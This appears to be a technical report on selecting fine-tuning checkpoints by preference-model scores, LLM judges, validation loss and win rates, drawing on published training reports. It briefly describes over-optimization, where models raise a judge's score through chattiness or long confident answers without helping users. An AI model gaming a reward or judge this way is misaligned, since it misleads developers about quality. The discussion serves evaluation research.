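# Choosing checkpoints of instruction-tuned models with a preference model

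## Checkpoints, metrics and preference models

Checkpoint selection is the choice of one saved copy of a language model from the several saved during training. A developer teaching a model to follow instructions saves its weights at intervals and normally keeps only one copy for users or for the next stage of training. Developers commonly choose by the loss on held-out examples and scores on standard tests, and many simply keep the last copy. Some instead use a preference model, a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers, which scores an answer by how likely people are to prefer it. The best-known users of this method are Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who built InstructGPT at OpenAI and described the work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

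### Supervised fine-tuning and its checkpoints

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It generates text by picking one, appending it and repeating the process. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a model that continues documents, which is different from answering questions. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook on the later stages of training, shows this with Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida and scraps of web text.

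Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns such a model into one that answers. The developer collects prompts with example answers and continues training on these alone, with the same objective of predicting the next token. Usually only the answer's tokens contribute to the loss, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2*, so the model learns to respond to prompts rather than write them.

At each training step, the software computes the loss on a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. One full pass through the data is an epoch. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one step, so a training run yields an ordered series of checkpoints, c₁ to c_T. For example, in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) saved one every 25 steps and one at the end, which gave them 10, 11 or 31 candidates per run, depending on the run's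 length.

The last checkpoint has had the most training, but it is not necessarily the best. Training lowers the loss on the training answers, and a model can keep getting better at reproducing those while its answers to new prompts stop improving or get worse. Repeated passes over a small dataset encourage the model to memorize particular wordings. Too high a learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments) can also destabilize a run late in training. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) describes such runs, which finished with a loss on held-out examples far above their earlier minimum.

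The last checkpoint is still a reasonable choice. Picking it takes no extra work, so Chang and colleagues use it as the baseline that any selection method has to beat.

A developer can save several checkpoints and choose among them later, or score each as it appears and keep only the current best. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) allows for both. Keeping only the best saves disk space, but the developer can't return to the discarded checkpoints if the score proves to be a poor guide.

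### Validation loss, benchmark scores and win rates

Validation loss is the average negative log-probability that a checkpoint gives to the tokens of reference answers held out of training. For prompts $x_i$ with reference answers $y_i$, the loss of checkpoint $c$ is

$$L(c) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_j \log p_c(y_{ij} \mid x_i, y_{i,<j})$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the $j$-th token of answer $i$, $y_{i,<j}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $N$ is the number of answer tokens in the whole set. Suppose a reference answer has three tokens and the checkpoint gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.105, 0.693 and 0.223, and their average is 0.34. Lower is better, and a checkpoint that was certain of every token would score zero. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of this loss (1.41 in the example) and so puts checkpoints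 in the same order.

The checkpoint generates no text when this loss is computed. At each position it receives the reference answer's earlier tokens, regardless of what it would have written, and the formula uses only the probability it assigned to the next reference token. The loss therefore measures the probability of one particular wording, and assigning high probability to an equally good answer in other words does not lower it. Since $N$ counts tokens, a single reference answer of 600 tokens weighs as much as thirty answers of 20 tokens each.

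A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that an automatic rule can score. MMLU, one of the most widely used, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the score is the share that the model answers correctly. In Sebastian Raschka's example, 14,000 right answers out of 16,000 make 87.5%. To find the model's answer, evaluators usually either compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, or let it write a full response, extract the final answer and check for an exact match, according to Lambert in *Lecture 12*. The extraction can fail, so that a correct answer in an unexpected format counts as wrong. Automatic scoring also needs a checkable answer, so no such rule exists for a short story or a letter of complaint.

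Win rates cover the open-ended cases. Someone or something compares the answers of two models to the same prompts, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which one model's answer comes out ahead. The usual treatment of ties, which walkinglabs' *Evaluation*, a page of an online course, writes out, counts each as half a win:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{N_{\text{win}} + 0.5\,N_{\text{tie}}}{N_{\text{win}} + N_{\text{tie}} + N_{\text{lose}}}$$

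A model with 96 wins, 24 ties and 80 losses on 200 prompts has a win rate of 54%, counting each tie as half a win. This figure means little without knowing the opponent and the judge. Ouyang and colleagues compared their models against their own largest SFT model because its performance was near the middle of the group. Some published win rates are "length-controlled", meaning that a statistical adjustment removes the part of the result associated with differences in answer length.

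### Training a preference model

A preference model is trained on people's comparisons of answers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeler between four and nine answers to one prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt supplied between 6 and 36 comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the other answer $y_l$.

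A preference model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. The new layer produces a single number, $r(x, y)$, for the prompt $x$ and the whole answer $y$, instead of a probability for every possible next token. Papers on reinforcement learning call this a reward model because they use the number as the reward.

What connects the numbers to the comparisons is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. If one writes each strength as $e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can take any value, and divides top and bottom by the winner's term, the formula becomes

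$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Training adjusts the model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average over all comparisons of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the preferred answer scores 1 higher than the other, the model predicts that people prefer it 73% of the time, and the loss on that pair is 0.31. The table covers a few other score differences.

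| Score of preferred answer minus score of the other | Predicted preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a score of 2.4 is meaningful only in comparison with another score from the same preference model. The formula also assumes that people's preferences place all answers to a prompt on one line from worse to better, so it cannot represent a group of labelers who on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert treats it as a useful approximation that worked in early systems and remained in use.

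Like a preference model, an LLM judge evaluates answers, but it is a general language model prompted to compare two answers or grade one. A typical prompt tells it to act as an impartial judge, explain its view, and finish with a verdict for the first answer, the second or a tie. Nobody needs to collect comparisons first, and the developer can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt. A preference model learns its criteria from its training comparisons, so changing them requires retraining.

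Preference models and LLM judges also differ in how many judgments they need to evaluate a series of checkpoints. A preference model scores each answer separately, so ten checkpoints and 500 prompts take 5,000 scores. An LLM judge that compared every checkpoint with every other would need 45 comparisons per prompt, or 22,500 in total. To avoid this, evaluators usually have the judge compare each checkpoint's answer with one fixed reference answer, and they report a win rate. This report uses "learned judge" for both preference models and LLM judges where the difference does not matter.

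### The selection procedure

With these pieces, selection by a preference model goes as follows.

1. Fix the prompts. The selection set should resemble what users will ask and should share nothing with the SFT data or with the comparisons that trained the preference model. Put a separate set of prompts aside as the independent test set.
2. Generate an answer to every prompt in the selection set from every checkpoint, with the same decoding settings throughout.
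3. Score each answer with the same preference model.
4. Average the scores of each checkpoint.
5. Choose the checkpoint with the highest average, and write the choice down before going on.
6. Measure the chosen checkpoint on the independent test set, next to the final checkpoint of the run.

In symbols, with $y_i^c$ for the answer of checkpoint $c$ to prompt $x_i$ and $n$ prompts in the selection set, the choice is

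$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i, y_i^c)$$

Decoding settings are the rules for turning a model's probabilities into text. They determine whether the model always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or samples at random, how much randomness it allows, and where it must stop. These settings affect the quality of the answers, so a checkpoint could win only because its settings were more favourable. Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt. Chang and colleagues use it, though with selection signals other than a preference model. With random sampling, part of the difference between two checkpoints is due to chance, and generating several answers per prompt reduces that part.

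Every checkpoint has to answer the same prompts because the preference model was trained only to compare answers to the same prompt. Its scores for a recipe and for an answer to a legal question are therefore not necessarily on a common scale. If it scores all recipes high, this doesn't affect the comparison between checkpoints as long as they all answered the same recipe prompts, because the excess cancels when one checkpoint's average score is subtracted from another's.

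When checkpoints are compared by average score, a few answers with extreme scores can decide the result. Suppose checkpoint A scores 0.2 higher than checkpoint B on four prompts and 1.5 lower on a fifth. B has the higher average, by 0.14, but selection by win rate would pick A because it has the better answer on four of the five prompts. Neither rule is wrong, but only the average depends on the size of the score differences.

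An independent test set needs more than prompts worded differently from the training prompts. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by user, so that nobody who contributed training prompts also contributed validation or test prompts. One person's requests tend to resemble each other, so a random split would have put near-copies on both sides.

### Three meanings of "overfitting", and over-optimization

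In the textbook sense, overfitting means a model gets better on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. People who write about checkpoints use the word for three different events.

A model's answers may still be improving after its validation loss has passed a minimum and begun to climb. People say that such a run has begun to overfit, and measured by the loss, it has, but the loss can rise without the written answers getting worse. Suppose the reference answer has "large" where the checkpoint gives most of its probability to "big". If further training cuts the probability of "large" from 0.10 to 0.01, the loss on that token doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but under greedy decoding the checkpoint still writes "big". Growing confidence can therefore raise the average loss even as the rest of the text improves.

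People also say that a model overfits a benchmark when its score rises but users get no better answers. The test questions, or close copies of them, may have been in the training data (contamination). Training may have taught little more than the answer format that the scoring rule requires. Or the developer may have chosen data and settings by their scores on that benchmark so many times that the model is tuned to it in particular. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, also applies the term to chat benchmarks with an LLM judge, where a model can raise its score by becoming chattier.

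The remaining event concerns the choice of checkpoint and doesn't change the weights. If ten checkpoints are equally good, their average scores on any limited set of prompts will still differ a little, and the highest average will overstate how well that checkpoint does on new prompts. The expected overstatement is the selection bias. It tends to grow with the number of candidates and shrink with the number of prompts. The independent test set is meant to expose it.

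Over-optimization is a different problem. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the case where optimizing a proxy for the real goal first improves the real goal and then harms it. Here the proxy is the preference model's score and the real goal is what people would prefer. The score can keep rising, even on new prompts, after quality has stopped improving. Lambert gives the example of long, confident answers that help nobody. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measure over-optimization as the gap between the score the developer optimizes and the score from a "gold" preference model that stands in for people.

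Scoring answers to new prompts with the same preference model will expose a checkpoint that won by luck, but detecting over-optimization requires an outside judgment, preferably from people. Picking one of ten SFT checkpoints is only mild optimization if the preference model had no part in the training. But some developers build their SFT data by rejection sampling, in which they generate many answers to each prompt and train only on those that a preference model scores highest. If they then use the same preference model to choose the checkpoint, its errors affect both the training data and the choice.

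## What developers report about choosing checkpoints with a preference model

In a 2020 project on summarizing Reddit posts, before it built InstructGPT, OpenAI set aside 1,913 validation posts for choosing between models during development and left them out of the published evaluations. Its researchers trained their supervised models for a single epoch, so they had less to decide about when to stop training than about the learning rate, for which they tried at least seven values. They also selected the preference models themselves, training each from three to ten random starting points and keeping the version that did best on development data.

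Searches like these take many training runs and make results hard to repeat. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's project without them. They used one learning rate throughout, one epoch of SFT and four random seeds, and they also reported the failed runs. Their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models did better than OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. Because the models differ in size, the comparison doesn't show what OpenAI's searches contributed.

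### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs. The models began to overfit on validation loss after the first epoch, but further training raised both the preference model's score and the labelers' ratings. Ouyang and colleagues therefore chose the final models by their average preference model score on validation prompts. They say they found this score "more predictive of human preference results" than validation loss, but they give no correlation or table to support the claim.

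The InstructGPT team tried seven learning rates for the two smaller models and five for the largest, and also tuned the number of epochs. The learning rate fell gradually to a tenth of its initial value by the end of each run, so a model trained for four epochs differs from the checkpoint at epoch four of a 16-epoch run, when the learning rate is still high. InstructGPT is therefore stronger evidence that a preference model can guide the choice of a whole training recipe than that it can pick one checkpoint from a finished run.

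The conditions were favourable in one respect, because the preference model was scoring the kind of text it had been trained on. Most of its training comparisons involved answers from SFT models.

The team used the preference model to choose the SFT models that served as finished models for comparison, but relied partly on loss to choose the starting models for InstructGPT. It trained these starting models in separate SFT runs of only two epochs, with 10% pretraining text mixed in, and picked the learning rate that gave low losses on both the example answers and the pretraining text. They then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to raise the score. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain why they chose the two groups differently. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning would raise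 the preference score anyway, so a starting model mainly needed to keep its general abilities.

The InstructGPT team also used the preference model to choose checkpoints for two competing models. It made these by fine-tuning its largest GPT-3 model on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, which are collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. For FLAN, the preference score levelled off after about 400,000 examples, and the team chose the highest-scoring checkpoint, at 896,000. For T0, it compared two runs and again chose a checkpoint at 896,000 examples, from a run that continued to 1.28 million. Once scores level off, chance probably has a large effect on which checkpoint scores highest, but the choice also matters less. Choosing checkpoints this way made the comparison fairer to FLAN and T0, because a model tested at an arbitrary checkpoint might lose for that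 reason alone. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT to both.

Two of the paper's authors competed to find text that, placed before a user's instruction, would make the original GPT-3 follow it better. Each spent an hour searching and submitted two candidates. The winning text was the one that gave GPT-3 the highest score on the validation prompts, again according to the preference model.

### Open Assistant's correlations

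Open Assistant, an open-source project to build a chat assistant, published some numbers on how the two kinds of measure disagree. According to *Report (draft)*, unfinished training notes from April 2023, the training team rated answers by hand and found that accuracy on held-out data (the share of reference tokens that the model predicts correctly) did not alone indicate the quality of the answers. The team then scored generated answers with two preference models, with 6.9 and 1.4 billion parameters, and compared all four measures by Spearman correlation.

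| | Token accuracy | 6.9B preference model | 1.4B preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | −0.95 | +0.62 | +0.26 |
| Token accuracy | | −0.50 | −0.19 |
| 6.9B preference model | | | +0.88 |

A Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the same items. If $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ items without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

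It equals +1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The signs in the table need care because lower is better for loss, while higher is better for accuracy and preference scores. The −0.95 between loss and accuracy therefore means that they almost always agreed on which model was better. The +0.62 means that models with a worse loss tended to get a better score from the larger preference model, and the −0.50 shows the same conflict for accuracy. Developers who chose by loss would have tended to pick models that the larger preference model ranked low. The conflict nearly disappears with the smaller preference model.

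The page does not give the number of runs behind the table. For a given number of runs, the formula can produce only certain values, and eight is the smallest number that allows all six values in the table. If there were eight runs, a correlation would have to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The agreement between the two preference models would meet that threshold, but neither +0.62 nor −0.50 would.

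The project fine-tuned models from two families, Pythia and LLaMA, which divide text into tokens differently, so their average losses per token aren't on the same scale. If the table mixes the two families, part of the conflict could come from the choice of pretrained model. The table also leaves out the team's own ratings, so it can't show whether the loss or the preference model was closer to what people thought. The agreement between the preference models doesn't settle this, since models with similar training can make the same mistakes.

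### Choosing by hand and with a trained judge

Researchers at Meta also distrusted validation loss, but they had people read the answers. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples for 15 epochs. They found that perplexity did not track the quality of the generated text, so they picked a checkpoint between the fifth and tenth epochs by hand, using 50 development prompts. These prompts had no reference answers, so the researchers could not have computed a loss on them.

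An appendix gives the evidence against choosing checkpoints by perplexity. During training, perplexity rose on 2,000 held-out questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, but so did the grades ChatGPT gave answers for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 6. Zhou and colleagues saw similar trends in models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. However, their usual grading procedure used LIMA's own test prompts, which came from other sources. If they followed it here, they measured perplexity and helpfulness on different prompts, which may explain some of the mismatch.

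Choosing by hand avoids the errors of a preference model, but with 50 prompts it can detect only large differences. The people who wrote those prompts had also written 200 of the training prompts, so the development set probably resembled the training data more than users' requests would. The paper doesn't describe a scoring rule, so the choice is difficult for others to repeat.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, automated this kind of judgment by fine-tuning a LLaMA model to compare two answers. PandaLM chooses the first answer, the second or a tie, then writes a reason and an answer of its own. Its 300,000 training comparisons came from GPT-3.5 instead of people. To reduce noise, the developers dropped every case in which GPT-3.5 changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the answers.

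Wang and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of PandaLM to choose training settings for five models of similar size. Each model had 80 candidates, which combined five stopping points (the end of each epoch from one to five), four learning rates, two optimizers and two learning-rate schedules. PandaLM compared the candidates one after another within four blocks of 20, and then compared the four winners. For the baseline, the researchers trained the same models with the standard settings of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. These settings use three epochs of training and the last checkpoint.

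People then compared both versions' answers to 170 prompts. On average over the five models, they preferred PandaLM's choice on 79.8 prompts and the version with Alpaca's settings on 25.2, with 65 ties. If ties count as half a win, PandaLM's choice had a win rate of 66%. With GPT-4 as the judge, its win rate over the same five comparisons was 56%.

This is the clearest evidence from human judges in the early reports that a learned judge can find a better model, but it doesn't test checkpoint selection on its own. Wang and colleagues used PandaLM to choose the learning rate and optimizer as well as the stopping point, and they did not compare its choice with one made by validation loss. Alpaca's settings were also not tuned for most of these models, so improving on them may have been easy. The search and the final comparison appear to have used the same validation set. Using human judges keeps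 PandaLM's errors out of the final comparison, but a candidate that happened to suit those 170 prompts would still look better than it is.

The winning settings used four or five epochs where the paper gives the number, so the judge favoured longer training than the default, as InstructGPT's preference model had done. PandaLM matched people's verdicts on only 59% of individual pairs, with three possible verdicts for each pair. A judge that makes many mistakes on single answers can still identify the better of two models over many prompts, provided its mistakes don't systematically favour one of them.

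### Llama 2 and stopping by win rate

Such systematic errors become more likely when the preference model used for selection also supplied the training signal, as it did for Llama 2-Chat, Meta's chat model of July 2023. Meta trained five successive versions with reinforcement learning, called RLHF-V1 to V5. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the team trained several variants for each version and picked the best based first on scores from its latest preference models, to save money and time, then had people evaluate the major versions. Checkpoints are chosen the same way, although these candidates included different variants as well as different stages of training.

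Meta recognized the risk, so it checked that its preference models' scores matched people's stated preferences. It also added a more general preference model, trained on a variety of open-source comparisons, to detect drift away from human preference. An additional model like this is useful to the extent that its training data differ from the original models'.

The report also shows that the choice of judge can affect the size of a measured improvement. By Meta's preference models, Llama 2-Chat overtook ChatGPT in helpfulness and harmlessness after the third version. The team acknowledged that this measure could favour its own model and repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as judge, presenting the answers in random order. Llama 2-Chat's lead shrank, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Such a discrepancy matters more when the candidates are neighbouring checkpoints, because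 the differences between them are usually smaller.

A later project used an LLM judge to decide when to stop training. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, describes models trained to obey limits such as "300 words or less". They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate preference model. The team saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and at the end of each epoch, then evaluated it in two ways:

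- On 253 ordinary prompts, GPT-4-Turbo compared the new checkpoint's answers with those of the previous checkpoint.
- On a version of the prompts with length limits, the judge compared its answers with a fixed set of answers from three strong models.

The team averaged the two win rates and stopped training when the average fell.

This rule is hard to interpret because the win rate on ordinary prompts is measured against the previous checkpoint. Suppose the second checkpoint beats the first on 60% of these prompts, and the third beats the second on 55%. Each checkpoint scores better than the one before, but the win rate has fallen by five points. Unless the result on the length-limited prompts makes up for the drop, the rule stops a run that is still improving. Comparing every checkpoint with the same fixed answers, as the team did for the length-limited prompts, avoids this problem because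 a lower win rate then means a worse result. Chance can also trigger the rule, because a win rate near 50% on 253 prompts has a standard error of about three percentage points.

### Selection rules in research papers of 2025 and 2026

Several recent research papers describe their checkpoint selection rules in detail, though they contain little information about what large developers do with their commercial models. The signals behind these rules vary widely, and none of the papers below uses a preference model's average score to choose SFT checkpoints.

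The cheapest of these rules reuses scores that training has already produced. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* looks at the last few training steps before each checkpoint, takes the prompts on which the model was least certain, and averages the rewards there:

$$\text{Score}(C) = \frac{1}{|W_p(C)|}\sum_{s \in W_p(C)} R_s$$

$W_p(C)$ is the hardest $p$ percent of the samples in that period, for example 3%, and $R_s$ is the average reward over the answers to sample $s$. This method requires no extra answers, but each checkpoint's score normally comes from different prompts, and from answers that slightly earlier versions of the model wrote. A checkpoint can therefore score higher than another because its hard prompts were easier.

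*Shapley-based Data Valuation* uses recorded preferences and no judge at all. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), the selection set consists of held-out pairs with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. With $\bar\ell$ for the average log-probability per token, the rule calculates for each pair

$$m = \big[\bar\ell_{\text{new}}(y^+) - \bar\ell_{\text{old}}(y^+)\big] - \big[\bar\ell_{\text{new}}(y^-) - \bar\ell_{\text{old}}(y^-)\big]$$

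where "old" is the model before this stage of training. The best checkpoint is the one with the most pairs for which $m$ is positive. Averaging per token keeps long answers from dominating. But $m$ is also positive when both answers have become less probable and the rejected one has fallen further. Like validation loss, the rule uses no answers that the checkpoint itself writes.

At the other extreme, *PragReST* (2026) selects checkpoints with the same judge that supplied the training reward. The project used reinforcement learning to teach models to understand implied meaning, and it saved a checkpoint after every training step. To avoid choosing by hand or taking the last one, the team generated a new selection set with 100 examples per task type, tested every checkpoint on it, and picked the one with the most answers that the judge accepted. The paper acknowledges that this selection accuracy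 is the training reward on new data, not a separate measure. New questions alone can't reveal over-optimization, so the final tests matter more here. The team ran them on benchmarks that shared no items with the selection set.

For SFT, Chang and colleagues compare using the last checkpoint with selecting one by validation loss, exact-match accuracy or agreement between checkpoints. The agreement rule finds the most common answer to each prompt across all checkpoints and selects the checkpoint that gives those answers most often. It doesn't require known correct answers but, like exact match, it works only for short answers.

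Of these papers, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) gives the most information about the checkpoints it did not choose. It covers models trained to disclose behaviours hidden in them. The team had eight checkpoints per setting and 100 prompts. They split the prompts randomly in half, chose the best checkpoint on one half, measured it on the other, and repeated this 200 times. In all settings but one, they reported the checkpoint that won most often. In the exception, step 125 won 156 of the 200 splits, but the team preferred step 25 because its disclosures were broader. They also published the result for step 125, which succeeded on 99 of the 100 prompts and was within one percentage point of step 25, so the choice made almost no difference to the headline result.

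Ouyang and colleagues give no such figure for InstructGPT. They remark that more epochs improved human ratings, which implies that labelers rated models from more than one stage or length of training, but they don't publish those ratings. Their paper shows that a leading developer chose a model by preference score, and why, but not how much better that model was than the one with the lowest validation loss. Measuring the difference would take human ratings, on new prompts, of at least three checkpoints from the same run: the last, the one with the lowest validation loss and the one with the highest preference score.

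## Validation loss and judged quality compared within training runs

Several research teams have tracked both validation loss and answer quality across checkpoints of the same run. They measured quality with an LLM judge or by checking final answers. Their results can show whether the checkpoint with the lowest loss gives worse answers than another, but not whether a preference model would have found a better one, because none of the teams used a preference model's score. In most of these runs, the loss reached its minimum early and the answers kept improving afterwards. The main contrary evidence comes from O'Neill and colleagues, who compared training settings instead of epochs and found that lower loss went with better answers.

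### How loss can rise while answers improve

As the earlier example of "large" and "big" showed, growing confidence in a token other than the reference raises the loss without changing what the checkpoint writes under greedy decoding. The loss on a single token has no upper limit, so a checkpoint can pick the reference token more often than another checkpoint and still have a higher average loss if it is very confident when it picks a different token.

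Suppose checkpoint A gives the reference token a probability of 0.6 at 70% of positions, where it ranks first, and 0.3 at the others, where it doesn't. A later checkpoint B gives it 0.99 at 80% of positions, where it ranks first, and 0.01 at the rest. Their losses are

$$L_A = -(0.7\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3) = 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72$$

$$L_B = -(0.8\ln 0.99 + 0.2\ln 0.01) = 0.01 + 0.92 = 0.93$$

B agrees with the reference at more positions than A does, 80% against 70%, but A has the lower loss, so selecting by loss picks A. Nearly all of B's loss comes from the 20% of positions where it disagrees with the reference. B would also match the reference more often under random sampling, drawing the reference token 79% of the time against 51% for A.

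B's high loss comes from overconfidence. Raising the temperature can correct this without changing any greedy answer, because it evens out the probabilities but keeps their order. If only two tokens compete at each position, a higher temperature can turn B's probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.8 and 0.2. B's loss then falls to 0.50, while no temperature brings A's below 0.69. A developer who suspects that overconfidence is raising the loss can check by recomputing each checkpoint's loss at the temperature that minimizes it.

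Overconfidence can't explain every conflict between loss and quality. In Open Assistant's notes, loss and token accuracy almost always ranked models the same way, but their rankings tended to differ from those of the larger preference model. One possible explanation is that a reference answer is rarely the only good answer.

Suppose an answer could begin in four equally good ways, and the reference answers use each of them equally often. A checkpoint that gives each of the four first words a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 at that position. Another checkpoint gives one of the words a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and its average loss there is 3.46. Readers would be equally happy with both checkpoints' openings. Token accuracy has the same problem, because it also compares the checkpoint with one particular wording.

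### Chat answers after the loss minimum

*Instruct-SkillMix* (Kaur, Park et al., 2024) reports validation loss and judged quality for every epoch of a chat model's training. The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 15 epochs on 4,000 synthetic examples. After each epoch, the model answered 100 held-out instructions, and GPT-4-Turbo judged its answers against reference answers. The team picked the checkpoint with the highest length-controlled win rate. They also reported all 15 checkpoints' scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, an 805-prompt benchmark with the same judge.

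| Epoch | Validation loss | Win rate, held-out instructions | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 20.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 (lowest loss) | 1.18 | 20.4% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 1.19 | 27.8% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0% | 28.2% |
| 11 (judge's choice) | 2.19 | 52.8% | 29.8% |
| 15 (last) | 2.24 | 44.1% | 30.8% |

Both win rates in the table are length-controlled. The loss nearly doubled between the epoch where it was lowest and the epoch the judge picked, while the win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 13 points. The loss and the first win rate come from the same 100 held-out examples, so a difference in prompts can't explain the conflict between them, though it might in LIMA.

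Most of the improvement came early. By epoch 5, the win rate on AlpacaEval had reached 28.2%, and the loss was only 0.12 above its minimum. Epochs 2 and 3 had almost the same loss, but their win rates differed by more than six points. A developer who treated the first few epochs as tied on loss and chose the latest of them would have closed about half the gap.

The last checkpoint did about as well as the judge's choice, and the one-point difference between them could be due to chance. The judge's contribution in this run was to rule out the early epochs, which a developer who kept the last checkpoint would also have avoided. The table therefore supports using a judge rather than validation loss to choose a checkpoint, but it doesn't show that using a judge is better than simply keeping the last one.

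The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the lowest-loss checkpoint. The learning rate fell to zero over 15 epochs and was still above 95% of its peak at the end of the second. A two-epoch run in which the learning rate decayed fully to zero might have done better than 16.5%. GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the training answers as well as judging the results, so part of the rise in win rate may come from the model imitating the judge's style more closely.

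### Tasks with checkable results

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), by researchers at Stanford and New York University, provides evidence that the conflict also occurs outside open-ended chat, where quality is a matter of opinion. It covers a 3-billion-parameter model trained as an agent that answers factual questions and may search Wikipedia up to four times before answering. The training data contained one to four demonstrations (complete search sessions by a much larger model) for each of 1,000 questions.

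The researchers saved a checkpoint after every epoch. They computed the loss on demonstrations for 818 other questions and measured accuracy on a further 3,000. In 10 of the 11 runs with a recorded loss, the first epoch had the lowest loss, but the most accurate checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, with a median of 3.9.

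These figures are slightly too large because the researchers used the same questions to choose the best checkpoint and to score it. Comparing the first checkpoint with the last avoids this selection bias. The last was more accurate in all 12 runs, by 1.6 to 6.6 points. The table gives the accuracy of the four longest runs.

| Demonstrations per question | Epoch 1 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
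| 1 | 45.4% | 51.7% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 48.0% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| 3 | 48.6% | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 52.1% | 53.9% |

Each figure has a margin of error of nearly two points, so most differences between epochs 3 and 7 are too small to interpret. The improvement between epochs 1 and 3 appears in every row.

The validation loss in these runs rose in steps, jumping each time the model began another epoch on the same demonstrations. This pattern is consistent with the model becoming more confident in wordings it had memorized, although the researchers didn't test that explanation.

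Each question had one correct answer but many ways to reach it. A different search query could find the same fact, but the loss would still count it as a mismatch. The loss also measures how well the model continues the larger model's sessions. When the agent works alone, it has to continue from its own searches, including bad ones, which the reference demonstrations don't cover.

*AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) reports a similar result for a model that tutors students. The tutor picks a teaching strategy, such as a hint or a worked example, and writes feedback to a student who has not yet solved a problem. Another language model plays the student, and a session ends when the student answers correctly or the tutor has sent five messages. The team chose the checkpoint that helped the most simulated students solve their problem, so the choice was based on correct answers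 instead of a judge's opinion.

On mathematics problems, the chosen checkpoint scored 91.92% on the validation set, and the lowest-loss checkpoint scored 88.55%. The set had 297 student-problem pairs, and the simulated students had solved 194 of them before the tutor wrote anything. Of the remaining 103, the chosen checkpoint led to 79 correct answers and the lowest-loss checkpoint to 69.

A difference of ten cases is modest, and it probably overstates the real one because the team chose and scored the checkpoint on the same 297 cases. The baseline is also uncertain. The paper's table of training variants uses lowest-loss checkpoints throughout and gives 90.24% for the variant the team adopted. If that is the right comparison, the gain shrinks to five cases.

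Chang and colleagues found the smallest differences. Their tasks had short answers, and they did not use the test questions to select checkpoints. The lowest-loss checkpoint scored 0.70 percentage points below the last one in 60 runs on mathematics and 0.96 points below in 12 runs on commonsense questions. Choosing by the accuracy of generated answers beat choosing by loss by 0.71 and 1.05 points, respectively, but did not clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. As in the chat run, the lowest loss was a worse guide than generated answers, and neither team found a checkpoint much better than the last one.

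### Lower loss and better answers across training settings

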